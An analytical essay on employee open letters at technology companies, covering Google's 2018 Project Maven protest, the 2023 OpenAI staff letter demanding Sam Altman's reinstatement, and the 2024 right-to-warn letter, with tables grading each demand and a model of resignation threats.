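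The spokesman's point has some merit either way, because people who sign on the first day have heard mainly from the organisers. But it does not apply to the at least 800 people who signed after his reply appeared in the press.

### Meetings, resignations and refused work

In Kim's account, Greene seemed unprepared at the company meeting and did not reassure her audience. One woman said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, and asked what voice employees had apart from the question session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being able to ask the question was her voice, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim thought this was true but said almost everyone found the reply tone-deaf.

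Employees who disliked the contract had now heard colleagues object to it in front of the whole company, so the objection was common knowledge. This may explain why at least 1,500 people signed the letter that day and the next, though more people also learned about the letter at the meeting.

Google then invited all staff to three two-hour meetings, one each for its American, European and Asian offices. Managers said they wanted to hear every opinion, "even the unpopular ones", and Kim believed they hoped some employees would defend the contract. Kim, who was not a neutral observer, said that none did. Someone who attended debates hosted by Greene told Gizmodo (2018) that the speakers included both supporters and opponents and stressed how hard it was to write a policy on the ethical use of AI. A company spokesperson said the software flagged images for humans to review and was intended to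 save lives and spare people tedious work.

By mid-May about a dozen employees had resigned or were resigning in protest. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. They were a tiny share of some 80,000 employees, but quitting shows much stronger feeling than signing a letter. They explained their reasons in a document that circulated inside the company. One had realised they could not in good faith recommend Google to anyone, and saw no reason to stay. Besides Maven, some mentioned Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity.

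Nine engineers put pressure on Google in a different way, by refusing to build a security feature called an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive government work. Bloomberg reported that after hearing the engineers' objections, Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, said the company would postpone it. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the refusal helped set off the larger protests. But the nine had limited power to stop the work, because the feature was not very difficult and Google could easily have given the job to other engineers.

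Support also came from outside Google. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, launched a petition asking Google to abandon Maven and asking other technology companies to refuse Pentagon work. In May academics published a letter supporting the employees, with more than 90 signers at first, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. The Intercept counted more than 700 signers by 1 June.

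The academics asked for more than the employees had. Their letter, reproduced in Casilli's *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018), also called on Google to keep personal data out of military operations and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Academics could sign without fear that Google would fire them, and they also had connections at the company. One signer, Terry Winograd, had supervised the doctoral studies of Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Kim thought the letter put great pressure on Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, who was also a professor at Stanford.

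### What Google decided in June 2018

On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The decision surprised the organisers, some of whose supporters were becoming discouraged.

Six days later Google published its AI principles, which listed seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy. One was weapons and other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and another was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search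 and rescue.

On the same day, in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) refused to end the existing contract early. "Google Cloud honors its contracts," she wrote, adding that it was working with the Pentagon to meet its obligations in a way consistent with the new principles.

### How much the letter contributed

The evidence that employee protest led to the decision is fairly direct. Greene told staff that the company was changing course because of the backlash, according to a Gizmodo report summarised in The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped to head off a rebellion. But "backlash" could cover the letter, the resignations, the nine engineers, the academics and the press, and neither report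 separates them.

Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the letter, and executives had feared it from the beginning. In leaked emails that The Intercept published on 31 May, the day before Greene's announcement, Li called the contract "red meat to the media" and urged colleagues to protect the positive image they had built for Google's AI. The emails also showed that Google expected $15 million from the contract, although Greene had told staff it was worth "only" $9 million. Kim said exposing misleading statements like Greene's hurt the leadership as much as anything else the campaign did.

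The timing suggests that the emails could have hastened the announcement. They cannot fully explain it, because Google had already told the New York Times that the principles it was drafting would rule out the use of AI in weaponry. Neither publicity nor the letter was enough by itself, since Google had defended the contract for almost three months after the first press report and for about two months after the letter passed 3,100 signatures.

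Worries about recruitment are harder to treat as a separate cause, because employees can create them by writing a letter. Tarnoff argues that engineers are expensive to hire and train and can usually find another job, so they can threaten a company's profits just by showing that they are unhappy. That would explain how 5% of the staff could influence a decision without stopping work. The argument is plausible, and at least one employee who left had stopped recommending Google to others. However, no executive is on record as saying that recruitment decided the matter.

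The leaked emails are evidence against the remaining explanation, that the letter succeeded only because Google had little at stake. Google could easily do without the contract's $15 million over 18 months, but Black expected spending to grow to $250 million a year, 25 times Google's initial $10 million a year. She also described Maven as directly related to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning a contract worth $10 billion over ten years that Google hoped to win.

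Her forecast may have been too optimistic, since she worked in sales. It may also have referred to the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme, of which Google would have received only part; its share of the first deal was between 50% and 60%. Even so, Google gave up the part of the business that might have become large and insisted on completing the small part, which suggests that money alone did not decide the matter.

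The protests therefore probably caused Google to let the contract lapse, but it is unclear how much the letter added to the other forms of protest. It probably helped most by showing that the dozen people who resigned and the nine who refused work had thousands of sympathisers. Without a signature count, managers could more easily have treated them as isolated cases.

### The case against the letter

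If the aim was to keep AI out of drone warfare, the letter failed. A month after the news broke, the Pentagon allocated another $100 million to Maven. By March 2019 the project had links to Anduril Industries, a defence start-up, according to The Intercept (2019). Google also said it was supplying open-source software, which the military could have kept using without the company's help. The academics countered that Google was also providing engineering expertise.

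The signers had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology, and that the participation of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the contract less risky for Google. On this view, an employee may reasonably refuse to help with something that will happen anyway. Kim added that a refusal at one company encourages workers elsewhere to refuse too. Tarnoff recounts that within a month of Google's decision, employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce had written letters against their companies' government contracts. This shows that the tactic spread, but not that the Pentagon found it harder to hire contractors.

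Other critics thought the work was worth doing. An opinion article in the New York Times in May argued that Google should continue with Maven because it served American national security. Kim said that the article was poorly received inside Google, where many employees came from countries that the American military had harmed, and that even some people who opposed cancelling the contract thought it misunderstood an international company. Its unpopularity with Google's staff does not make the argument wrong. Someone who believes better image analysis helps soldiers avoid mistakes would see the lapse of the contract as a loss, whoever took over the work.

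About 95% of full-time employees did not sign the letter, and nobody asked them to vote, so a manager could fairly object that employees who supported the project had no way of being counted. The organisers could answer that they were making a request, which the company was free to refuse, and that Google had not consulted the staff before signing the contract either.

### Grading each demand

Google's response looks different for each part of what the signers requested.

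| Request | Google's response in 2018 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel Maven immediately | Continued until March 2019, with no renewal | Partly granted |
| Draft and publicise a policy | Published its AI principles on 7 June | Granted |
| Make the policy clear | Excluded weapons, but judged other technologies by their "principal purpose" | Partly granted |
| Rule out all warfare technology, for ever | Excluded weapons, kept other military work and reserved the right to adapt | Partly granted |
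| Cover contractors | Did not mention them | Not granted |
| Enforce the policy | Promised "concrete standards", but named no enforcer or penalty | Unclear |

The first demand had the more solid result because Google set an end date for its work on Maven that anyone could check. Google continued the work for nine more months, though Kim thought it should have stopped at once.

In response to the second demand, for a policy that would prevent another Maven, Google published principles that did not clearly prohibit Maven itself. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) appeared the same day as the principles and called the pledge vague in its headline. Software that picks out vehicles in drone video is not a weapon, and Google could argue that its principal purpose was to help analysts rather than to injure anyone. Greene evidently believed that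 the company could complete the contract without breaking the principles.

The principles may still have had some effect. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, wrote that the protests made Google wary of any project that would help the American defence industry. But The Intercept (July 2019) reported that some employees were concerned Google was still getting advanced AI to the Pentagon and the police indirectly, such as through financial and technological support.

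Pichai told employees in 2018 that he wanted principles that "stood the test of time", according to Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018). The ban on weapons and surveillance lasted just under six years and eight months, until Google published revised principles without it on 4 February 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They added that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security".

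Google replaced the ban with a promise of human oversight and due diligence to keep its AI in line with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to Quartz. A company can meet that standard while building weapons, since international law permits many of them. The blog post announcing the change did not mention the old promises. In a letter to the company, Senator Markey's office called some of its language vague.

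Google therefore partly granted the second demand in 2018, but by 2025 it had withdrawn the central part of that concession. When Google agreed in 2026 to let the military use its AI on classified networks, employees who wrote another letter could no longer cite a company rule against weapons.

### Asking for something with a date attached

Of the things the signers wanted, ending work on Maven was the one Google came closest to granting in full, and the renewal date made this easier. Google could wait for the contract to lapse. Cancelling at once would have meant breaking an agreement, which might have made other customers wonder whether Google would abandon them too. An employer also has less reason to refuse a demand it can grant without admitting a mistake, and Greene could present the outcome as normal business, telling staff that "we've always said this was an 18-month contract".

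Such a concession is easier to grant because it doesn't require the employer to break a promise. Google may have given up a great deal of future revenue, but nobody had yet promised it that revenue, and the company kept its word to the customer. An organiser choosing a demand should therefore consider which promises the employer would have to break, as well as how much money it would lose.

The Google organisers asked for immediate cancellation and got non-renewal instead. Their stronger demand may have helped by making non-renewal look like a compromise, in which case a letter that asked only for non-renewal might have won less. But a demand that looks impossible can put off hesitant colleagues, who see no point in taking a risk for it. One case is not enough to tell which effect is larger. Organisers who want the benefits of both a strong demand and an achievable one could ask the company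 to cancel now or, failing that, to announce by a set date that it will not renew, though managers will then know that the signers would settle for non-renewal.

Precise wording matters more when the demand is for a policy. The signers did not define "warfare technology", so Google decided what the term covered. They might have done better to name the disputed work and ask for a rule against "software that identifies people or vehicles for military targeting". Fewer people might have signed, because a broad phrase lets each reader imagine the policy they prefer. But managers would have found it harder to meet the demand with a rule that still allowed Maven.

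A policy also has no renewal date unless someone writes one in. Google could revise its principles at any time, and employees had no fixed occasion to defend them. They could have asked for a yearly review and 90 days' notice to all staff before any change. The company might have ignored that promise too, but a notice period would have been easy to grant, and it would have given employees time to find out how many colleagues objected before a change took effect.

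Demands that are easy to grant can also achieve little. A manager who already plans to drop a project can present its end as a concession and gain goodwill. The leaked forecasts make this unlikely at Google, but employees elsewhere will seldom see their company's internal emails. Before signing, an employee might ask what the company would do differently if it agreed. If nobody can tell her, the demand is probably too vague or too small.

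Organisers also have to learn early enough when a contract ends. When most of Google's staff heard of the Maven contract, it had about a year left, and they needed three months to get an answer. If the news had come out in January 2019, the company might have renewed before the letter had gathered many names. The people most likely to know the end date are those who sell the contract or work on it, and an organiser who knows none of them may not hear of a renewal until the company has signed it.

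## Adding a threat to resign: OpenAI, November 2023

In 2018 Google's employees did not say what they would do if the company refused their demands. OpenAI's employees were more explicit in a letter that almost all of them signed on 20 November 2023. It warned that they might resign and join Microsoft unless the board stepped down and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Two days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

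### Five days without Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested. All the subsidiary's investors had to accept that OpenAI's charter "always comes first", according to Fortune (2023), so the directors did not have to favour profit over the mission of developing AI that benefits humanity.

On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

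Talks about Altman's return took up the weekend. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that the directors had agreed in principle to resign, then wavered and missed a Saturday afternoon deadline for averting mass resignations. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Soon after midnight in California, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI unit there. News of the staff letter came about six and a half hours later, according to the time stamps in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*.

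Much of the evidence about that weekend comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. Most of the witnesses had their own conduct to defend. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

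### What the signers threatened to do

The full text appears in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The signers wanted all the current directors to resign. They also wanted the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a technology executive with close ties to Altman, and Hurd was a politician who had served on OpenAI's board.

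The wording of the threat is not quite consistent. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which did not commit them to leaving. Two sentences later they wrote that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. A hesitant employee could rely on the milder wording when signing, but the directors still had to prepare for the signers to leave.

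The employees also set no date for resigning, saying only that they would act "imminently." Saturday's reported deadline had already passed without a mass resignation, and if a second had too, they would have seemed to be bluffing. Leaving the date open avoided that risk, but it also allowed the directors to delay.

The signers made their resignations depend on the board's answer and promised one another nothing, so an employee who signed still did not know how many colleagues would leave with her. In a conditional pledge, each might instead have agreed to resign on Wednesday if 500 others did.

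The letter's harsh tone made it harder for either side to back down. The signers called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they could not work for people who lacked competence. Staying on under the same board would then have been awkward, which made the threat to resign more believable. But a director who resigned might seem to be accepting the insult, whereas Google could let a contract lapse without admitting a mistake.

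### How the count rose on Monday

Employees gathered the first several hundred signatures before the public saw the letter. On Sunday night, dozens of them had posted the same sentence on X, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so anyone deciding whether to sign could already see the names of many supporters. Some staff stayed up all night debating what to do.

Murati signed first, according to trial exhibits described in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). During the night, Altman texted her to ask whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter". Altman, whom the signers wanted back, therefore knew about the letter before the board received it and took an interest in its timing.

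Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that around 500 people had signed at first, and the journalist Kara Swisher put the number at 505. Later that day, Zahn's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit in protest* (2023) reported nearly 600. The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) quoted totals announced by two employees, about 650 from Lilian Weng and then 730 from Will Depue.

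| Time on 20 November (Eastern) | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff | Yet to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9:50 am | 505 | 66% | 265 |
| Later, time uncertain | Nearly 600 | 78% | 170 |
| Later, time uncertain | About 650 | 84% | 120 |
| 5:10 pm | 738 | 96% | 32 |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% | 23 |

An employee who saw the count at 505 learned that most of her colleagues had signed and that the board could hardly dismiss them all, so she had less reason to be afraid of signing. She also learned that OpenAI would lose most of its staff whatever she did, if they meant what they had signed, which gave her more reason to fear being left behind.

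Once the letter had 650 signatures, it had met the condition of anyone who would sign only after 80% of the company had. By 5:10 pm only 32 people had not signed, few enough for colleagues to work out who they were. Another signature was by then unlikely to change the board's mind, but signing could still make a difference to someone who had not yet done so.

Of the 265 people who had not signed when the letter became public, 233 (88%) had signed by 5:10 pm. Only nine of the remaining 32 signed later that day. Some of the other 23 may have firmly disagreed, and some may have been on holiday. The true number of non-signers may also be slightly lower, since the headcount of 770 is rounded.

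### What Ilya Sutskever's signature added

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, signed the letter. He had voted to dismiss Altman, but shortly before the letter became public he posted that he deeply regretted taking part. Staff had been pressing him to change sides all weekend, according to The Irish Times.

Sutskever's change of mind may have reassured cautious employees who suspected that the directors knew something terrible about Altman that they could not reveal. He had seen the directors' evidence, so if he was willing to sign, employees could reasonably conclude that it was not so terrible. No number of ordinary signatures could have given them that reassurance. His change of mind did not give the signers control of the board, because the other three directors could still outvote him.

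Ilya Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that he thought they should dismiss Altman (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. At the Musk v. Altman trial, he said he later signed the employee letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). He called his reversal "a Hail Mary" (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v Altman day 9*, 2026).

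Murati's signature could mislead colleagues in the same way. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. Yet both signed a letter in which employees complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. The complaint may have been literally true, since the directors had not shown the memo to the staff, but an ordinary signer was unlikely to guess that two of the most senior signers had helped produce such evidence.

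The executives thought Sutskever's signature mattered a great deal. Early on Monday Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked whether it was for real this time, she said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed.

### Why leaving was a real option

Threats of mass resignation are usually hard to make credible, because some workers would find another job much more easily than others. OpenAI's staff, however, could write that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees".

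It was important that Microsoft's offer covered all OpenAI employees. Other companies were also recruiting that Monday, and Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, described Nadella and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, as leading a "feeding frenzy". But Benioff's offer to match salaries was for researchers. Without Microsoft's offer, recruiters and office managers would have had no such offer, and the board might have expected everyone except the researchers to stay.

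Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were planning to quit en masse, and that he did not want recruiters to hire them away one by one. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that by 18 November he had asked Microsoft's lawyers to prepare the paperwork for a new company. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, told the court that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats". Her testimony is the best available evidence on this point because she was one of the people the staff were threatening.

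The staff could also follow Altman and Brockman, who were already on their way to Microsoft. People who resign separately go to different employers and lose their colleagues, but an OpenAI employee who moved to Microsoft could expect to find much of her old team there if the others went too.

Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were planning to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without Altman. Keach Hagey, a journalist who wrote a book about Altman, said that employees stood to make millions of dollars each and "figured our equity is worthless if Sam leaves" (quoted in TWiT, *Optimist's gambit behind Sam Altman's OpenAI firing and triumphant return*).

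A coming share sale normally keeps people at a company, since anyone who resigns beforehand may miss it. But OpenAI's sale depended on Altman's return, so employees who stayed would not get the money unless the board gave in. This gave even those who did not much care who ran the company a reason to sign the letter.

### When 10% leave and when 90% leave

Suppose an employee has shares worth $2 million, a typical package over four years according to Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really really did not want to go work for Microsoft*. Microsoft would pay her the same salary, so she only has to consider the shares. If 10% of her colleagues leave, she expects her shares to keep 90% of their value. If 90% leave, she expects them to keep 5%, because little of the company would remain.

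Microsoft has promised to match her whole package, but only verbally, so she values the promise at $1 million. She then subtracts $200,000 because she would rather not work there.

| Her choice | If 10% of colleagues leave | If 90% of colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at OpenAI | $1.8 million | $0.1 million |
| Join Microsoft | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |

She is $1 million better off staying in the first case and $700,000 better off leaving in the second. If the value of her shares falls steadily between the two cases, leaving becomes the better choice once about 57% of her colleagues, or roughly 440 people, leave. She most wants the board to give in, since she would then keep the full $2 million and her present job.

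The same threat can therefore be empty or serious depending on what employees expect of one another. Nobody gains by resigning if they all expect everyone to stay, or by staying if they all expect everyone to resign. They could all leave even though each would have preferred OpenAI to survive.

For 440 employees to leave, 87% of the signers would have had to carry out the threat when the letter had 505 signatures, but only 59% when it had 747. The late signatures strengthened the threat even if many late signers were less committed than early ones, because the directors could assume that four in ten signers were bluffing and still fear losing the company.

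This calculation leaves out the order in which people resign. Each of the 440 would have preferred to wait until the others had gone, and since Microsoft had offered everyone a job, they would probably have lost little by waiting. The directors could reasonably hope that nobody would hurry to resign. The example also leaves out OpenAI's exit agreements, which became the subject of a separate dispute in 2024.

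### How many of them meant it

Within weeks, some current and former employees told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff to bring Altman back, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reported that they saw Microsoft as slower and more bureaucratic, and that they would have lost the chance to sell their shares. Some also doubted that Microsoft would match their pay.

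These accounts are anonymous, and people gave them after the crisis, when it was easy to say that they had been bluffing. They also do not show that everyone would have stayed if the board had refused. The employee in the example dislikes Microsoft but still leaves once enough of her colleagues do.

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she feared the staff would end up at Microsoft without Altman, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She believed Microsoft would care even less about AI safety. Although the letter threatened a move to Microsoft, she signed it hoping to prevent one. The letter also declared that the directors were incompetent and that Altman should return, but her testimony supports only his return, and only as a way of keeping OpenAI together.

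Other signers defended the letter at the time. Noam Brown, a research scientist, wrote on X that everyone at OpenAI was united and that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Even Brown was predicting what would happen to the company rather than judging whether Altman had misled the board.

Money, loyalty to Altman and fear for the company all led employees to sign. The 747 signatures strongly suggest that nearly everyone wanted the crisis to end with Altman back, or was willing to say so, but they are poor evidence that the signers had examined the board's complaint and rejected it, especially as the board had told them so little about it.

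Six months later, Goldman (2024) wrote in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* that the unity of November looked like a distant memory. Sutskever had resigned that May, and OpenAI soon disbanded his team, which worked on controlling very powerful AI. This suggests that the signers had agreed on less than the number of signatures implied. It does not prove that they were insincere, because people can agree sincerely in an emergency and fall out later.

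### Pressure to sign

Some staff signed because they felt they had to. In the Business Insider report, employees described pressure from colleagues to sign. It is unclear how many felt this way, because nobody surveyed the staff and people who signed reluctantly may not have wanted to admit it.

The pressure to sign at OpenAI was unusual because so much of the management supported the letter, whereas Google employees who signed open letters were opposing their bosses. OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had run the company until the night before, was listed first, and other executives had signed too. An employee whose manager asked her to sign could not easily tell whether this was a request or an instruction.

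Employees could also face retaliation for not signing. The board might punish signers if it won, though it could hardly dismiss most of the company. But if Altman won, he would return to an office where all but a few people had publicly asked for him. An employee could worry about being one of those few even if Altman threatened no one. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, an online discussion among people who mostly had no inside knowledge, one commenter compared the missing names to a public list of those who disliked the boss.

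Under the signing rule described earlier, an OpenAI employee faced a risk whether or not she signed. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that the board will dismiss her if she signs, and a 5% chance that her career at OpenAI will end if Altman returns and her name is missing. If losing her job would be equally bad either way, she is safer signing, whatever she thinks of the letter.

The first 505 signatures probably measure genuine support better than the last 242, because the early signers could not yet see that refusing would make them conspicuous. But this difference should not be exaggerated, since the early signers included Murati and Sutskever, who had both helped build the case against Altman.

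Organisers who want to know how many employees actually agree with a letter could hold a secret ballot, or collect names privately and publish only the total. Either method would make it easier to refuse to support the letter. A secret ballot would also weaken a threat to resign, because nobody would have to follow through on their vote, and the directors could not tell whether the people they most needed had voted to leave.

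### What the staff got

The board agreed to most of the demands within about two days.

| Demand | Settlement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All current directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats; Adam D'Angelo stayed | Mostly granted |
| Appoint two lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined; Hurd did not | Granted in substance |
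| Reinstate Altman | Returned as chief executive, at first without a board seat | Granted |
| Reinstate Brockman | Returned as president, without a board seat | Granted, unless the signers also meant his board seat |

D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, had voted with the others to dismiss Altman. Over the weekend he was trying to get the board to agree on new members, according to one of Altman's texts. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, so the old board was represented on the new one.

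The signers had written that they would leave unless "all current board members" stepped down, and one member did not. On a strict reading, they should then have resigned, but they stayed, so they would accept less than they had demanded. If the directors had known this, they might have held out for more than one seat, but they could only have found out by refusing and waiting to see who left.

It also helped that the signers used the words "such as" and named two directors only as examples. The board could see what kind of person they would accept, but Hurd's appointment was not a condition. Google's staff had not defined "warfare technology", and the policy they got could still allow the work they objected to. OpenAI's staff left open only who the directors would be, and anyone could check whether two new ones had joined.

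The signers did not ask who would choose the directors, and Microsoft had considerable influence over the choice. Nadella acknowledged vetoing some candidates and approving others. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business during the Maven protest, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Taylor told the court that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Microsoft's role might still have disappointed signers who took "independent" to mean independent of OpenAI's largest investor.

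### Microsoft, the investors and the letter

The letter was one of several pressures on the directors. Investors were exploring legal action. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors were considering writing down their stakes to zero, apparently to force the board out. OpenAI's customers were enquiring with its competitors. Microsoft was ready to accept Altman's return to OpenAI if the board resigned and the company changed its governance, which was close to what the staff wanted.

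There is good evidence that the letter alone was not enough. At the end of Monday, despite its 747 signatures, the directors were still refusing to resign and were prepared to test whether staff would really quit, according to a person whom The Irish Times described as having direct knowledge of the negotiations. Murati had predicted this the night before in a text to Altman, saying the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

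But the outside pressure depended heavily on the staff. Microsoft could offer 770 jobs but could not make anyone take them. Investors could threaten to write off their shares largely because the company would be worth little without its researchers. Nadella said he had feared that employees would leave en masse, which would have been bad for both companies.

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and that it strengthened Altman's hand by making the staff's threats more credible. On her account, the danger of losing the staff moved the board. The staff's threat or Microsoft's offer alone would probably have failed, or at least taken much longer to work.

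It is harder to say what the letter added to the threat, because people were already talking about mass resignations on Saturday, two days before it appeared. Until Monday, though, the directors' evidence for the threat came mainly from the executives, who wanted Altman back. The letter gave them hundreds of employees' signatures. Employees could also see from it that their colleagues were prepared to threaten resignation, which made them more likely to leave if the talks failed.

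The board gave in within two days of the letter, after a weekend of talks had failed. But Microsoft's offer to hire the employees came out on the same morning as the letter, so the timing can't separate their effects. The letter probably hastened the settlement and may have been necessary for it. Employees planning a similar letter have reason to be cautious about this example, since few will find a company worth trillions of dollars immediately willing to hire all of them.

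### The board's side

The directors thought they were doing their job. Toner told the court that they had dismissed Altman for "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. She said, for example, that he had wrongly told colleagues that the legal department had approved releasing a new model without a safety review. A nonprofit board cannot supervise a chief executive whose word it cannot rely on, and its duty is to the mission rather than to the staff.

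The signers emphasized a remark that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever recalled that executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply is defensible as a statement about a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, because a charity can do more harm than good by surviving. But it must have sounded appalling to hundreds of people whose jobs and savings were at stake. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that these were definitely not among them.

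The board also briefly had an outside option of its own. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival AI company, would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had proposed it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. After that, the directors had to choose between reinstating Altman and risking the loss of almost all the company's staff.

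The directors handled the dismissal badly, as several people on their own side later said. Shear publicly criticised the process on his first day. Sutskever, one of the directors, called it "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Toner said that Murati had been "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. Meanwhile, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

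Staff deciding whether to sign had therefore heard a detailed case for Altman and almost none against him. The directors could have published a few specific examples on Friday, before anyone started collecting names. This might have exposed their sources and led to a lawsuit, and many employees would have signed anyway. But an employee with doubts about Altman would have had examples to cite to her colleagues, and would have known that they had read them too.

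The settlement also had a downside for some signers who cared about safety. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Nadella said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". The signers had asked for independent directors but hadn't specified what those directors should know. An employee in Campbell's position could have asked for a safety expert on the new board before signing, though it would have been late to propose a change with 500 names already on the letter.

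## Publishing with few signers: the right-to-warn letter, June 2024

Less than seven months after 747 OpenAI employees signed the letter to their board, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies developing advanced AI to let staff speak openly about its risks. They did not represent a majority of staff and made no threat, so the letter could only work if readers believed them.

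### Thirteen signers and seven names

| Employer and status | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All signers | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Eleven of the 13 signers came from OpenAI, and eight had already left the company they were listed under. The five named OpenAI signers, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, were all former employees. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked there, was the only current employee to sign by name. He had previously worked at Anthropic, which is why press reports included Anthropic among the signers' companies.

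Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter and are listed separately below the signers. SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) described them as prominent computer scientists known for foundational contributions to machine learning.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, 18 days before the letter, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, she wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. She thought this was likely worth millions of dollars.

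The secrecy made it harder for employees to learn what others thought. A former employee might have said nothing because she was content or because she had signed the agreement, and she could not tell her old colleagues which. People still at OpenAI could easily mistake her silence for approval.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, and that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage.

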